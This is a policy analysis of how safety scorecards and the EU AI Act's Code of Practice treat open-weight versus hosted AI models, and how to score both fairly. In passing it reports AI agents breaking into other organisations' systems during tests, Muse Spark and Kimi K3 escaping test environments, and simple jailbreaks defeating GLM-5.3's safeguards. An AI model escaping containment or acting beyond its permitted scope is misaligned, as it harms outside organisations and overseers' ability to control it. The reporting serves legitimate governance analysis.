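A publisher therefore has to do more before release. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for later improvements in a model's abilities and for users switching off its safeguards. Both are more likely with a downloadable model, so its margin should be wider. But the Code doesn't specify how wide, and each company sets its own limits for acceptable risk.

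The reporting deadline is another weakness. A company must give the AI Office its report on a model's risks by the day of release, though it can sometimes submit a shorter version by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. If the Commission finds a serious mistake in the report, it can still get a hosted model withdrawn, but it would be too late to withdraw a model that people had already downloaded.

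### The duty to secure weights and its exception

The Code of Practice is most specific about security. It lists controls such as 256-bit encryption, a register of every device that stores the weights, and background checks on staff. A company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. The attacks its security must withstand include one by about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million.

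The duty ends when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A company that releases its weights can therefore comply as fully as one that hosts its model. Specifying when the duty ends also resolves the ambiguity in SaferAI's containment criteria.

A company doesn't have to secure a model under this commitment if the model is less capable than at least one that people can already download. The reasoning is that stealing such a model adds little risk, because the thief could already download a better one.

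Hosts may benefit from this exception more than publishers do, because they keep their weights private for longer. If open-weight models lag by four months, as Epoch AI estimated, a new hosted flagship could fall under the exception within half a year. Most companies would still protect it for commercial reasons, but the Code would no longer require them to.

A single company can loosen the rule for everyone by publishing a stronger model, whether or not it has signed the Code. This resembles the moving baseline in arguments for releasing weights, but the damage is smaller because the exception covers only security. A company that relies on the exception must still assess its model's risks and safeguard it against misuse.

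The Code of Practice doesn't define "inferior" capabilities, which leaves room for dispute when two models lead in different areas, as Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro do. If Amazon had kept Ergo's weights private, it could have argued for the exception by citing Ergo's weaker scientific results, while the Commission could have cited Ergo's stronger results on software tasks. Requiring a model to be weaker in every dangerous area would be safer than comparing overall scores.

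### Which developers of open-weight models signed

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatories include Mistral, IBM, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, all of which have published the weights of some models. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot have not signed. Of the five companies with open-weight flagships in the 2025 transparency index, only IBM signed. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused because it believed the Code restricted innovation.

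Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt a company from the Act. But many of the strongest open-weight models come from companies that haven't signed it, so the Commission can't assess those models just by checking whether their developers follow the Code.

Mistral's signature also affects how to interpret its F from the Future of Life Institute, which found that Mistral had published no safety framework. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must adopt a framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy, but they need to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could therefore have a framework that the AI Office has read and the institute's experts have not. The institute was still right to record that none was public.

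### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can request information, obtain access to models for testing, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with companies and may use these powers if talks are not enough. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

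An order to withdraw or recall a published model would leave existing copies in use, so the threat of a fine has to deter the developer before release.

The first known cases involve companies that host their models. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the answers in early December, and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research. These cases may clarify how securely companies must contain models during tests, but they are unlikely to settle what a publisher must do after someone downloads its model.

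The requests could still matter to publishers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that they also cover outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. If the Commission comes to expect logs of individual user requests, publishers will need to know what it would accept instead.

### Two voluntary alternatives

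The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, published its Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment in October 2023. A developer chooses one of three capability levels and one of four release types, from closed development to open access, and receives advice for that combination. For frontier models, the partnership recommended starting with restricted access and releasing in stages before considering open availability.

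This approach avoids giving publishers advice they cannot follow. But it depends on developers classifying their models correctly, and a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is now ordinary. A company that hosts a model and also publishes its weights needs the advice for both forms of release. The partnership issued the guidance, which remains voluntary, for public comment and added a report on safeguards for open models in 2024.

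NIST, the US standards agency, instead wrote one set of advice for all developers. In January 2025 it published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), where "dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes. The draft is mainly for a model's original developer and covers everything from predicting threats to monitoring and disclosure, according to a summary by TrustThink (2025). In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed more advice for other companies in the supply chain. Such advice is especially useful for open-weight models that other companies host.

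NIST accepted comments on the draft until 15 March 2025 and does not appear to have published a final version. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the draft as still active as of August 2025. Even a final version would be voluntary, so a company could ignore any advice that did not suit its release.

### Whether results are fairer or only harder to check

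A rule that requires developers to achieve a result is usually fairer to those who publish weights than a rule that requires safeguards only a host can use, but it can still rule out publication. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon and no safeguard survives retraining, its developer can keep the risk acceptable only by withholding the weights. A company hosting the same model could perhaps release it behind strong filters, so the rule would treat the two companies differently because the risks differ.

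Checking is harder, but not equally so for every duty:

| Duty | What the Code specifies | Checking a host | Checking a publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Result | Inspect logs and how staff use them | Inspect searches and reports, without knowing what they missed |
| Access for evaluators | Result, with several methods allowed | Ask evaluators what access they got | The same for versions the company has not published |
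| Incident reports | Process | Compare reports with logs | Compare reports with news and victims' accounts |
| Robust safeguards | Result | Obtain access and attack the service | Download the model and retrain it |
| Security of weights | Controls, with substitutes allowed | Inspect the company's security | The same, until release |

Publishers' safeguards are easier to check than hosts'. Researchers can retrain a downloaded model without asking anyone, but the Commission needs a host's cooperation to test a hosted one. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that an EU regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the technical means companies must use to provide access. Such tests also require staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 people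 when enforcement was about to begin.

Letting companies set their own limits makes checking even harder. If a developer has chosen a lenient limit, even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities can't show whether its risks are acceptable. METR had a similar problem with gpt-oss, when OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds for biology. The Code improves on this by requiring companies to justify their limits to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

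A list of required controls would be quicker to check than results, but a control may exist without protecting anyone who uses a downloaded copy, as with Z.AI's rollback. For safeguards and access, checking results seems worth the extra work because outsiders can test them. Results are less informative for monitoring and incident reporting, since a publisher that finds no misuse may have searched carefully or hardly at all. For these, the Commission would learn more by asking where the publisher looked, how often, and what it did with the reports it received.

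## Which criteria assume hosting, and what can replace them after download

The EU Code of Practice lets a company replace a listed security control with another that achieves the same objective. The same idea helps sort scorecard criteria. A criterion is host-dependent if only the party running the model can fully meet it. A publisher may still have an equivalent control, meaning a different measure that reduces the same risk by a comparable amount. A measure that reduces the risk by much less, or only for some users, is a partial substitute.

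After download, a single control can still work in some settings but not in others. For example, a publisher can often find out what people do with its model on public websites while knowing nothing about what they do with it on private machines.

### Monitoring copies that others run

Monitoring is supposed to reveal abuse while someone can still stop it. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of this model must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic is also preparing a system that runs automated checks on requests and answers stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Although the data would stay with the customer, Anthropic would still run the model and could refuse to serve a customer who evaded the checks. Someone with a downloaded copy could delete the checks and keep using the model.

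Download counts are the easiest figure for a publisher to get, but they measure little besides a model's popularity. One download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly. A publisher could not tell from gpt-oss-120b's three million monthly downloads whether a criminal group had downloaded it.

Modified versions are more informative. People who remove a model's refusals often share the result on a hub (a website such as Hugging Face where developers publish weights) and label it "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared. OpenAI can find these with a simple search and see how quickly people removed the safeguards.

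Unlabelled versions are harder to recognise, but researchers can test statistically whether two models were trained independently or one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues report that comparing two particular models takes little computing power, while charting how all the models on Hugging Face are related would take millions of comparisons. A publisher's task is easier because it only needs to find descendants of its own model. For 10,000 uploads, checking every pair would take about 50 million comparisons (10,000 × 9,999 / 2), but checking each upload against one original would take 10,000. Current methods still work poorly on models merged from several parents, trained on another model's answers or deliberately disguised.

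A developer can also build a watermark into the weights, so that users cannot simply switch it off. It might be an unusual response the developer has taught the model, or a faint pattern in the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that common modifications can make watermarks undetectable. These include fine-tuning and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Even a durable watermark would identify the model, not the person using it. It might help investigators show that a fraudster's messages came from a certain model, but it would not alert the developer to the fraud.

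Companies that serve open-weight models to other people are a better source because they can see the requests. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The files take up 1.56 terabytes, so a user would need about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore probably go to a host.

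The developer learns of abuse only if the host reports it, and some hosts keep no records. *How far behind are open models* notes that researchers with confidential test questions may choose providers that retain no data. A criminal could choose the same providers to avoid leaving a record. A cloud company that only rents out machines may see that a customer is using 20 chips, but not which model is running or what the customer asks it.

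Developers rarely report using any of these methods. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of popular open-weight text models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Google and OpenAI, and found no mention of ways to trace a model's origin or spread. The developers may have done such work without describing it.

Monitoring therefore has a partial substitute where copies are public or a host cooperates, but none for private copies. Neither download counts nor watermarks would expose a spying campaign like the one Anthropic discovered in 2025.

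### Staged access before and after the weights are public

Staged access limits who can misuse a new ability while others prepare for it. Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a clear example with a hosted model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own.

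Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model. They included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

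Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved from finding software flaws to verifying, disclosing and repairing them. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, about a thousand times as many as it had given access. The partners' repairs protect many outside organisations that rely on their software, but only after those organisations install the updates.

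A publisher can run the same kind of programme before it releases a model's weights, as Z.AI did when it gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is for the general public and has safeguards that limit risky uses, while Claude Mythos 5.2 is for vetted organisations. Anthropic can grant or revoke a customer's access to Mythos at any time, but once a publisher has released a model's weights, everyone permanently has the same access.

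Casper and colleagues describe technical ways to make this step less abrupt. A developer could publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on a server, so nobody could run the whole model without the developer. But attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models, and nobody knows how well the method would protect large ones. Exchanges with the server also slow the model down. Another option is encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, but so far it can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, more than a thousand times fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

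Developers can also publish a smaller model first, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer before promising the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. This lets them see, at lower risk, how people modify and use the model, but they learn little about dangerous capabilities that only the larger model has.

### How much time a delay buys

Restricting a hosted model helps defenders only until a similar model can be downloaded. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long that takes for cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

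AISI also tested whether models could attack simulated networks without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI considers the network tests weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the lag might be shorter for a skilled attacker. Other estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the general gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. This may matter less for AISI's estimate, which comes from its own tasks.

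Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, released in August, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. That would put it level with those of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues rate GLM-5.3 higher, as similar in ability to Mythos Preview. If they are right, Anthropic's partners had a head start of only about four months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to twelve months, but by Anthropic's own account, a downloadable one arrived in less than three.

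Publishers host their models for much shorter periods before releasing the weights. Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, and Mistral published those of Large 4 after 23 days. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised on its Kimi site to release the weights by 4 November, a wait of 12 days. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on 5 November. Even Mistral's 23 days would add less than a fifth to a lag of four months.

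Outsiders can still test a model while it is available only through an API. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Moonshot offered K3 through an API at once and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models. This result gave Moonshot no reason to delay the release, but if K3 had scored 76%, the company would have had four days to go back on a public promise.

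Some problems take longer to emerge than a short hosted period allows. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to the public through an API on 9 July. On 5 August it disclosed that the model had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). The 27 days between release and disclosure are longer than the hosted periods of GLM-5.3, Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

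Z.AI's two-week delay also seems to have done little for the safeguards on GLM-5.3. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, which co-wrote Z.AI's safety framework, as knowing of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.AI said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the training comes with the weights.

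In simulated attacks by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so an independent replication would be valuable, but the result is consistent with GLM-5.2 refusing none of SaferAI's tasks.

Moonshot has tried to tie its releases to the lag behind proprietary models. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports the company's claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro is less capable in cybersecurity than proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. Moonshot also removed security-related material from the later stages of training, which cut the model's score on an internal test of writing exploits from 90.5% to 81.0%. Maier notes that 81% is still high for a model that anyone can download, and that outsiders cannot check the comparison with closed models.

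The three-month rule is also easy to meet. If open-weight models already trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, a developer can usually follow the rule without holding anything back. The closed models also have filters, so attackers may not have had three months of unrestricted use of them.

Staged access is an equivalent control before release, provided the publisher is prepared to stop if a test goes badly. After release, there is no substitute. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous release therefore has to act beforehand, yet the US government's voluntary review of new models reportedly leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy considers this a mistake, because publishing a model's weights doesn't make it less likely to cause harm.

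### Enforcing rules without accounts

A host can close an account quickly and without anyone else's cooperation, but a publisher has to identify the offender and then persuade a hub, a hosting company or a court to act.

Licences work best against businesses that operate in public. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires companies that sell access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison recalls that for K2, the previous generation, Moonshot had only required very large businesses to display the model's name.

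Moonshot can easily see which large companies offer K3 and can take them to court if they refuse to sign an agreement. It could use these agreements to require hosts to ban abusers and report serious cases, which would also improve monitoring. But the clause that Willison quotes is about revenue and doesn't require hosts to do either.

Public examples of developers using a licence to stop harmful use of downloaded weights are hard to find. Meta's ban on military use of Llama shows part of the difficulty. If the Chinese military has used Llama, as alleged, Meta would have to prove it and then enforce a judgment in China.

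Developers can also restrict who may download a model. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, somebody posted them on the internet forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but people kept sharing copies. Restricting downloads gives the developer a list of the first recipients and probably deters some abusers, but the restriction fails once a single recipient shares the weights. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of some advanced models only to verified users for approved purposes. Judging by the LLaMA leak, those users would probably need security close to the developer's own.

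Hubs can remove copies without waiting for a court, but the results so far are modest. Casper and colleagues report that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, even though few companies or governments would object to strict enforcement in this area. Thousands of text models openly labelled as uncensored remain on Hugging Face, so the hub apparently either permits them or cannot keep up.

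MacCarthy wants governments to ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment. He argues that a US ban could reach the platforms where users get the weights, such as Hugging Face, and the cloud companies where they run them, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that people share published weights around the world within minutes. Peng thinks a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the model anyway.

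MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child pornography, although some people break those laws. He argues that banning dangerous models would drive them underground and make them less attractive to ordinary users. He concedes that American law cannot easily reach foreign companies and data centres, and proposes working with China on this.

How well a ban would work depends partly on the model's size. Few people could store and run the 1.56 terabytes of K3 without a cloud company, so MacCarthy's argument is fairly strong for models like it. It is much weaker for models that run on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI systems within a year or less. A ban could delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but its effect would shrink as smaller models caught up.

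Licences, hub removals and bans together partly replace a host's enforcement. They can influence established businesses and make harmful versions harder for casual users to find. No measure can cut off an individual who already has a copy, as a host could by banning them.

### Responding to incidents when copies are private

A host can change or withdraw a model for everyone at once. Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline earlier in 2026 and restored access for a set of US organisations after the government lifted export controls on the model. Moonshot could not have withdrawn K3 this way after July, because even if it had closed its own API, the other providers and everyone with a copy could have kept running the model.

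MacCarthy writes that researchers found K3 had escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. The release of K3.1 Pro in October did not change any existing copy of K3.

Publishers can give warnings as well as hosts can, though they may have more trouble reaching their users, because they have no customer list.

Releasing a corrected version and having major hosts remove the old one can partly replace a rollback. Someone who values the flaw will keep the old version, but people without the hardware to run it will lose access if the main hosting companies stop serving it. This could affect most users of a model as large as K3, but would affect few users of a small one.

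None of these measures affects private copies. A model's weights are files that users can run without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot send them an update or a stop command. A publisher could supply software that checks for corrections, but users can run the same weights with other software that doesn't.

Help for defenders, by contrast, makes attacks less likely to succeed whichever copy of the model the attacker uses. Epoch AI gave an example in October 2026 involving Firefox, whose developers publish the code of their security fixes before all users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim.

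Z.AI cannot take this ability back, but the makers of Firefox can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would protect users from both hosted and downloaded models. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend similar measures in biology, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that a person with dangerous instructions would still have trouble getting the materials.

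Companies can also give defenders better tools. Cisco released Antares, a group of open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web. A publisher can share its test results with software makers before a release, giving them time to prepare. But other organisations must do much of the work, and some will be slow. A hospital with old equipment may not be able to repair it within a lag of four to seven months, however early the warning comes.

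Helping defenders therefore only partly substitutes for withdrawing a dangerous model, but it is the only response that also offers some protection against private copies.

### Benefits that hosting lacks

Publishing weights also has advantages that hosts cannot match. AISI notes that, besides using the model privately, organisations can adapt it to their own tasks, pay only for computing power, and depend on a version that the developer cannot change or discontinue. Anthropic's customers had no such assurance when Mythos 5 became unavailable. But a developer who cannot change downloaded copies also cannot repair a flaw in all of them.

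Open weights also help safety researchers. AISI's Model Transparency team does some work that requires access to weights, and Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. But some major open-weight developers give researchers no consistent legal protection, and some use licence terms or technical obstacles that hinder safety tests.

These benefits replace a host's controls only where they reduce the same risk. Outsiders who inspect a model can find that it is easy to misuse, so their work can partly replace the developer's own testing, but they cannot tell from inspection that a particular person is misusing it. Private use protects a hospital's patient records, but it also hides what a criminal does with the model.

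### Criteria sorted by what a publisher can do

The table below applies these findings to criteria from the scorecards and the EU Code of Practice, for a company that only publishes weights. "Independent" means the company can meet the criterion in the same way as a host, even if this takes more work. Criteria in the other two groups are host-dependent.

| Group | Criterion | What a publisher can do | What remains out of reach |
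|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Tests for dangerous abilities before release | Run the same tests, and also test retrained versions | Nothing |
| Independent | Safety framework, risk officer and whistleblower policy | The same as a host | Nothing |
| Independent | Security of the weights before release | The same as a host | Nothing |
| Independent | Early access for trusted testers | The same, if it is willing to withhold the weights | Nothing before release |
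| Independent | Emergency plan, drills and contact with governments | The same as a host | Nothing |
| Partial substitute | Monitoring for misuse | Search hubs and get reports from hosting companies | Private copies |
| Partial substitute | Filters on requests and answers | Supply filters, and remove dangerous material from training data | Users who switch off the filters or retrain the model |
| Partial substitute | Watermarks in the output | Build a watermark into the weights | Copies whose users have removed it |
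| Partial substitute | Enforcement of usage rules | Act against businesses and ask hubs to remove copies | Individuals with private copies |
| Partial substitute | Repair of a flaw | Publish a correction and warn users | People who keep the old version |
| None | Bans on individual users | Nothing once they have a copy | Everyone with a copy |
| None | Worldwide rollback or withdrawal | Nothing beyond its own download page and cooperative hosts | All private copies |
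| None | Access for vetted users only, after release | Nothing | Everyone else who downloads the model |
| None | Total number of queries | Nothing, since downloads do not measure use | Queries on private machines |

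## Scoring hosted and downloadable models on one scale

When a rubric contains a criterion that a publisher can't meet, such as banning users, the scorer has to decide how to handle it. The simplest choices are to give zero or leave the criterion out. Scorers can also give credit for a substitute, or for a credible plan to adopt the control once models reach a stated level of danger. Another option is to score hosts and publishers on separate scales.

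A hypothetical rubric shows how much the choice matters. It has ten equally weighted criteria. Six are neutral, meaning that hosts and publishers can meet them equally well, and four are host-dependent.

| Company | Release | Neutral criteria met | Host-dependent criteria met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hosted | 3 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 70% |
| B | Open weights | 5 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 50% |
| C | Hosted | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 30% |

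Of the things all three can do, B does more than A or C. C could have the same controls as A but has none of them.

### Zero for a missing control

The totals in the table give zero for every missing control, whatever the reason. This suits readers who mainly want to know which protections exist. Özcan and colleagues complain that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has shown how to achieve it safely. Giving zero counts that uncertainty against the publisher. The scorer also doesn't have to judge whether a substitute is good enough, and no company can raise its score by giving up a control.

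But B and C get the same four zeros, although C was careless and B had no way to earn the points. Even if B met all six neutral criteria, it would get its maximum score of 60% and still score below A, which met only half of them. The zeros also don't reflect how dangerous B's model is.

Scorers can fix part of this with labels. Ranking Digital Rights' *Methods & Standards* describes two labels for missing information in an index of internet and telecoms companies, which covers free expression and privacy. Researchers enter "No" if a company has published something that doesn't give users the information in question, and "No disclosure found" if they find nothing. Both score zero, but readers can tell them apart. A safety scorecard could likewise distinguish "not done" from "not possible for this release".

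### Leaving out what does not apply

Ranking Digital Rights also marks questions that don't fit a company "N/A" and excludes them from the company's average. According to its *Corporate Accountability Index Research Indicators* (2020), that year's index covered 14 digital platforms and 12 telecoms companies. Only the telecoms companies were scored on network shutdowns, and only the platforms were scored on the encryption of private messages. Twitter cannot shut down a mobile network, so marking it down for having no policy on shutdowns would make no sense.

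If the scorer leaves out B's four host-dependent criteria, B gets 5/6, or 83%, and overtakes A. There is a good argument for this result, since B met more of the criteria open to both. But the scorer is then marking A on ten criteria and B on six. Leaving out the four criteria for everyone would treat the companies alike, but A would drop to 50%, level with C, and get no credit for controls that protect people.

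The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining many measures into one score, explains that leaving out incomplete records gives unbiased results only if the omitted records are a random sample of the whole. The same applies to leaving out criteria, and B's four missing criteria are not a random sample, since all of them concern running a service. Leaving them out gives B the same score as assuming it would have met them at the same rate as the others, or about 3.3 out of four. The same assumption would have been wrong for Company A, which met half of the neutral criteria and all of the host-dependent ones.

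The bigger problem is that the rule encourages developers without host controls to publish their weights. If C publishes its weights, its four zeros no longer count and its score rises from 30% to 3/6, or 50%, even though it has added no safeguards. The public may lose little protection at first, because C had no host controls, but C permanently gives up the chance to add them for this model.

Not every host would gain. A would fall from 70% to 50% by publishing. If a host meets *n* neutral criteria and *h* host-dependent ones, publishing raises its score when

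n/6 > (n + h)/10, which simplifies to n/6 > h/4.

A host raises its score by publishing its model if it meets a smaller fraction of the host-dependent criteria than of the neutral ones. The rule therefore rewards companies for publishing models when their hosted controls are weaker than the rest of their safety work.

Ranking Digital Rights has less reason to worry that companies will change their business to avoid a question. A telecoms company won't sell its network to avoid a question about shutdowns, but an AI developer can stop being purely a host by releasing a model's weights for download.

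US hospital ratings have a similar difficulty. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, gives hospitals up to five stars based on five groups of measures. *Star Ratings Use Standardized Weighting of Measures* lists their shares as 22% each for safety, mortality, readmission and patient experience, and 12% for timely and effective care. It also explains that when a hospital has no score for a group, CMS spreads that group's share proportionally over the rest. For a hospital with no patient experience score, safety's share rises from 22% to about 28% (22/78).

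In a question session that the Quality Reporting Center (2016) transcribed, a participant objected that this could put hospitals with all the groups at a disadvantage, and argued that small hospitals consistently do better on patient experience. A hospital that lacks the group that would be hardest for it gains in the same way as C.

Scores based on fewer items also change more when a single result changes. The American Hospital Association's *Understanding CMS' Changes to Hospital Overall Star Ratings* (2022) reports that ratings remain volatile for hospitals with fewer measures, especially small and rural ones. In the invented rubric, meeting one more criterion would add 10 points to A's score but almost 17 to B's.

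### Credit for substitutes

Suppose B searches public hubs for modified copies of its model, has agreements with hosting companies to report abuse, and gets hubs to remove harmful versions. Under the classification above, these measures partly substitute for monitoring and enforcement. If B earns half a point for each of those two criteria, it scores (5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/10, or 60%.

This rule is attractive because it gives a publisher points only for the measures it takes. C would stay at 30% if it published its weights and did nothing else. If it also adopted the same two substitutes as B, it would reach 40%, but it could gain more by remaining a host and adding the real controls.

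Half a point is arbitrary, though. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and the same is true of partial credit. A scorer can at least check how much the comparison depends on the amount chosen. If each of B's two substitutes earns a fraction *c* of a point, B's score is (5 + 2c)/10, which lies between 50% and 70%, so B can at most tie with A. With three substitutes, B would pass A if each earned more than two-thirds of a point.

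The credit should also vary with the model. An agreement with hosting companies may deserve most of a point for a model as large as Kimi K3, but very little for one that fits on a laptop. Judging this takes more expertise than marking yes or no, and two scorers may well disagree.

Publishers also need to know in advance which substitutes count, so scorers could write them into the criteria. Similarly, the transparency index limits some questions to usage data that the developer has.

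### Credit for a credible plan

The idea of giving credit for a plan came up in 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch and asked for comments. One reader objected that the "deployment" category seemed to penalise companies for releasing models openly, which was not clearly bad at the time. The reader wrote that the label should be clearer if that was the category's purpose, and also pointed out that Meta did weigh costs and benefits, since it had held back image and video models because of deepfakes.

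A second reader at first thought this objection was wrong, but agreed after checking the criteria. The opening criterion was fair to publishers. A company could meet it by keeping its most powerful models private or behind an API, or by naming a result in its risk assessment that would make it stop releasing weights. But other criteria asked for particular controls, including enforcement and customer identity checks (KYC, or "know your customer"), which a publisher cannot consistently impose on people who download its model. The second reader also thought these controls weren't worth the burden for the models of the time, which posed little risk, and suggested asking instead for a credible plan to adopt them once models became powerful.

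Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed but had put little effort into fixing them, believing that a fix would not change any company's score. Stein-Perlman wrote that the criterion "use KYC" should technically become "use KYC OR say/demonstrate that you're prepared to implement KYC". The company would also have to name the capability or risk level at which it would start using KYC, and that level could not be too high. Stein-Perlman admitted that this principle contradicted some of the site's text, which described private weights as a requirement of the criteria.

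One participant in the discussion was uneasy about giving points for promises and firmly refused to extend the idea to security. The participant argued that a company should have to demonstrate that its weights are secure, because no demonstration of a mere capacity for security would be fully convincing. Still, a server that withstood well-funded professional testers would be reasonable evidence for part of that capacity. The distinction makes sense because a company can start checking customers on the day it launches a dangerous model, but a plan to secure the weights comes too late if thieves are already inside its systems by then.

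The best argument for crediting plans is that the score then depends on how dangerous the model is. If B's model is well below the stated level and B has a credible plan for all four controls, B could get full credit and score 90%. If B published a model above that level, the plan gets no credit and B stays at 50%. A rule that gives zero or leaves criteria out would score a harmless model and a dangerous one the same.

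Many companies already plan this way. METR found in August 2024 that every safety policy it studied set capability thresholds and called for stronger security and deployment safeguards as models approached them. SaferAI's ratings show that outsiders can grade such policies in detail. Stelling and colleagues add that new laws increasingly use these policies to hold companies accountable, which gives companies more reason to make commitments they intend to keep.

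Still, 90% for B looks too generous next to A's 70%, because A already has four working controls and B only plans to add its four. Half credit for plans would give both companies 70%, which may be fairer but is no less arbitrary than half credit for substitutes. Companies can also change their plans before they have to carry them out, as Meta did with its rule for high-risk models. Scorers would therefore have to recheck every plan for each edition and take points back from companies that weakened theirs.

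For a company that publishes model weights, a plan to adopt know-your-customer checks at a certain danger level is in practice a plan to stop publishing weights at that level. To judge whether the plan is credible, a scorer could look for a clear threshold, tests on retrained versions of the model, and a service with accounts that could replace downloads. A model that the company has already withheld would be better evidence than any of these.

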